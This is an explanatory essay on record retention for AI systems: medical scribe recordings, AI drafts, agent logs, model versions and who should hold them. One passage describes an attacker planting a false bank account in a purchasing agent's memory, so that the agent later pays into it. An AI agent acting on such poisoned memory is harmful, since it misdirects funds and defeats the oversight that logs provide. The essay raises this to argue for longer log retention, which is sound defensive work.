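The tax rule suggests keeping a source record for as long as someone could discover an error in the output and contest it. This works well when a process has a clear end. A police department can keep the footage and the AI draft until the prosecution and any appeals are over. An employer can look up how long a rejected applicant has to make a claim and keep the source records for that long.

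The test works less well in medicine. If an AI scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, nobody may notice until a doctor prescribes penicillin ten years later. Legal deadlines can be even longer. In England, someone injured by negligent treatment as a baby can usually sue until the age of 21, so a hospital that followed the test would keep recordings of babies' appointments for 21 years, even though almost none would ever be needed.

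A hospital could instead look at when patients query their notes. Suppose it records 1,000 visits a day and receives 200 queries about a year's notes: 140 within 30 days of the visit, another 40 by day 90, and the last 20 over the rest of the year. If the hospital keeps recordings for 90 days instead of 30, it holds 60,000 more at any time and can answer 40 more queries, or 1,500 recordings per additional query. If it keeps them for a year, it holds another 275,000 and can answer 20 more, or 13,750 per additional query.

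Given these invented figures, 90 days is a sensible default. The hospital would still need to read the late queries, because a patient with a serious injury may take longer to complain than one who notices a misspelled name.

Anyone who questions an output before its source is deleted should be able to stop the deletion. Ezell and colleagues propose the same for agent logs. They cite Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for up to two years if they broke its usage policies.

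For AI agents, it also matters when the retention period starts. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, warns that the EU's six-month minimum for logs may run out before anyone recognises an attack that builds up in small steps. If an attacker plants a false bank account in a purchasing agent's memory in January and the agent first pays into it in September, an investigator will need the log entry from January. It would be safer to keep the log of each change to an agent's memory for as long as the agent can use that memory, and to start the normal retention period only afterwards.

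### Keeping a random sample

Complaints can't show how often an AI scribe makes mistakes, because most patients never check their notes. A hospital can keep a small random sample of recordings for longer than the rest to measure the error rate.

Suppose a hospital keeps the recording and the AI draft from 400 randomly chosen visits, and a reviewer finds errors in 31% of the drafts, about the same rate as Fox and colleagues found in their census. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 400), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 26.5% and 35.5%. To halve the margin, the hospital would need four times as many recordings.

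A sample of 400 visits gives nearly the same margin of error for a clinic with 20,000 visits a year as for a health system with 20 million. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for catching AI providers that don't run a model as agreed, relies on the same fact. In its example, if a provider cheats on one request in ten and the test detects only 1% of those cases, checking about 3,000 random requests still gives a 95% chance of catching the provider, however many requests it handles.

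A sample can also show that errors are rare. If a reviewer checks 300 notes and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be about 5% (0.99^300).

These formulas assume that cases are independent. In the census, all 565 notes came from 142 consultations, and the published margin is about 4.3 points instead of the formula's 3.8, probably because notes of the same consultation tend to have errors together. A hospital should therefore spread its sample across doctors, clinics and days instead of keeping everything from one clinic for a week.

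A sample of 400 is also too small to give precise results for minorities. If 5% of patients speak with a certain accent, the sample will contain about 20 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be about 20 percentage points. The hospital could keep a larger share of their recordings, but it would first have to note which patients have the accent. It would then hold more data on those patients than on anyone else.

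A sample's main drawback is that it rarely contains the disputed case. If the hospital keeps 1% of its recordings after day 90 and a patient disputes her note on day 100, there is a 1% chance that the hospital still has her recording. Even if ten patients dispute their notes, there is a 90% chance that it has none of their recordings. A sample therefore can't replace the default period or the holds. When the hospital calculates its error rate, it must also exclude recordings on hold, unless they were already in the random sample.

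Some patients may say less if they know the hospital might keep their recording for longer. Restricting access to a few reviewers would help a little, but a patient with something to hide may not trust them either. The hospital could let patients opt out of the sample and still use the scribe, but if many opt out, the sample will no longer represent all patients. The Socioscope team records which organisations declined to take part, which helps it judge what its collection is missing. A hospital could count refusals at each clinic for the same reason, without keeping the audio.

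### What storage costs

Audio is cheap to store. A 20-minute recording at 32 kilobits per second, which is enough for clear speech, takes up 4.8 megabytes. A million of these recordings would take up 4.8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Storing them in the cloud would cost about $100 a month at a typical price of about 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Uncompressed audio at a quality common in speech recognition is eight times as large and would cost about $770 a month. The hospital with 1,000 visits a day would need nearly three years to make a million recordings.

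Transcripts take up even less space. The Socioscope's recordings average about 147 words a minute, so a 20-minute transcript would have about 2,900 words, and a million of them would take up roughly 18 gigabytes. Video costs much more to store. The Socioscope's files on one Argentinian farm-certification scheme, which include video, take up 7.9 gigabytes, and storing a million cases of that size would cost about $158,000 a month.

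Staff time costs more than storing audio. Listening to 400 recordings takes a reviewer 133 hours, and comparing them with the notes adds more. Someone also has to answer patients' requests, apply holds and check that deletion works. An organisation that says it can't afford to keep audio for 90 days is probably thinking of the cost of this work, or of lawsuits and data breaches.

### Keeping the model version

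An investigator can't rerun an AI scribe on an old recording without the same model, and companies withdraw models quickly. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report a median life of 16.4 months for 22 retired models from three providers. They point out that the EU's rule that technical documents be kept for ten years doesn't require anyone to keep the model running.

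Withdrawn models already make research harder to check. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found that 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, a third of those 20,575 papers included a model that its provider had shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version.

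A newer model is a poor substitute for a retired one. Ku and Siddiqui compared the decisions of Llama 3.3 70B with those of the replacement its hosting company recommended. The replacement reversed 19 of 50 approve-or-decline decisions (38%), 18 of them from approve to decline. The two models ran with different settings, which may explain some of the difference. Chance probably explains little of it, because the models rarely changed their decisions when asked again.

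The same thing can happen with simpler software. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes a credit model with no randomness, so each version always gives the same answer to the same case. The old version denied one application that the current version would refer. Only someone with the old version can reproduce the denial and test what caused it.

A model's name may not be enough to identify it. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) explains that a service may pass a request to another model when the usual one is down, and that the same name may refer to different versions over time. The log therefore needs to record which model actually answered. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes regulatory proceedings in late 2025 over Grok, xAI's chatbot, in which nobody could definitively distinguish the version that had produced harmful outputs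 from the version meant to fix the problem.

Keeping the model itself is easiest when its developer has published the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, which costs about $3 a month to store, though running it requires expensive hardware. If the weights aren't published, the customer depends on the developer to keep them. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, in January 2026. Anthropic could therefore bring back an old model for an investigation, but the promise doesn't give an outside investigator a right to use it.

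If nobody will keep a model available, its users can test it before it is withdrawn. Ku and Siddiqui recommend saving the raw answers from tests planned in advance. A hospital whose AI scribe is about to switch models could run its sample of recordings through the old model several times and save the drafts. An investigator could later use the drafts to estimate how often the old model left out an allergy, but not to answer a question that nobody had thought to test.

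### A possible schedule

The schedule below applies these ideas to a medical scribe. The 90-day period and the one-year sample are inferences from the examples above, and none of the sources proposes them.

| What to keep | For how long | When to delete it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source record (audio and transcript) | 90 days, and one year for a random 1% | At the end of the period, unless a query or claim is open | Ezell and colleagues for a default period with extensions; the rest is inferred |
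| First output (the AI draft) | As long as the signed note | With the signed note | California's rule for police drafts; its use in medicine is inferred |
| Final record (the signed note) | The usual period for medical notes | Under the existing rule | National Archives of Australia and Washington State Archives, which apply the same principle to public records |
| Model and prompt version | As long as any draft made with it | With the last of those drafts | Ezell and colleagues and Ku and Siddiqui for what to record; the period is inferred |
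| Log, without the conversation | As long as the signed note | With the signed note | Ojewale and colleagues for its contents; the period is inferred |

For police reports, the end of the case and any appeals would replace the 90 days. For an employer, the deadline for claims would.

The hospital has to delete the transcript at the same time as the audio, because the transcript reveals nearly as much. It can keep the draft longer, since the draft mostly repeats the signed note. But the draft may also contain invented facts, such as an allergy the patient doesn't have, so the hospital should store it apart from her medical record. Otherwise a doctor might read the draft and believe the invented facts.

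Ojewale and colleagues want the log to include the retention policy. An auditor who finds no recording for a visit could then see which rule applied on that date. Ezell and colleagues also recommend a change log for each new model version, which would show whether the supplier had changed the model, its training data or the surrounding software just before errors increased.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to look for hazards in the design of other systems. The tool stores only hashes of its prompts and answers unless the user asks for the full text, which is a reasonable way to limit data if the user has the originals elsewhere. The National Archives of Australia advises agencies that can't capture the inputs to at least note where they came from.

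Lawyers may object that anything kept under this schedule could be demanded in a lawsuit. A court can override access limits and order a hospital to unlock encrypted files. A short default retention period and a small sample limit what a court can obtain. Under this schedule, the hospital with 1,000 visits a day would hold about 93,000 recordings, roughly a quarter of what it would hold if it kept everything for a year. Legal protection for audit material would answer the objection more fully, but few hospitals can count on it yet.

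### Who should hold the records

Several parties usually produce an AI system's records. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build the logging and deployers configure and protect it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep the logs consistent. The party that produces a record isn't always the best one to hold it.

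| Who holds the records | Access for a checker | Incentive | Risk from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, such as the patient | Only if she agrees, so hard to sample | To keep whatever supports her case | One person's data |
| Deploying organisation, such as the hospital | Easy for its own staff | To find errors, but not to help people sue it | All its patients' data |
| Vendor | Needs the vendor's cooperation | To improve the product and protect its reputation | Many hospitals' data at once |
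| Independent body | Open to both sides under agreed rules | Little stake in the result, but it depends on its funders | Adds another target |

Tesla's missing snapshot and METR's dependence on OpenAI for transcripts are reasons not to leave the only copy with a vendor. A vendor can compare errors across hundreds of customers, which no single hospital can do, but the hospital should keep its own copy of anything it may need as evidence.

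An outside auditor isn't necessarily independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits by whether the auditors are independent people, whether they use the same AI models as the system they are checking, and whether the system's operator could have altered the evidence. An independent team that tests a system with a model from the same family, using logs that the operator can alter, gets a 0. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of independence covers only the people. Ku and Siddiqui likewise want anyone who claims an independent check to provide evidence, such as a signature from a verifier that the operator doesn't control.

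Splitting the records between two holders would avoid some of these problems. The hospital could store each recording in encrypted form, while an independent body held the keys and a hash of each file. Someone who broke into only one of them couldn't play the recordings. The hospital couldn't replace a recording undetected, because the new file wouldn't match the hash, and deleting one early would leave a key with no matching file. When the retention period ended, the independent body would destroy the key, making every encrypted copy unreadable, even one in a forgotten backup.

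The arrangement would also reduce the risk of surveillance at work. A manager who wanted to listen to a particular doctor's consultations would have to ask the independent body, which could refuse unless there was a query, a claim or a planned audit. The arrangement wouldn't protect anyone if the hospital or vendor had secretly kept an unencrypted copy.

A small clinic probably can't set up anything this elaborate and will leave its recordings with the vendor. It can still write the retention period, the random sample and the right to place a hold into the contract, and have the vendor send it each first draft with the model version. It should also put one named person in charge of holds and deletion. Tonkin and Tourte cite a study that found that more than half of research data-management plans didn't specify who was responsible.
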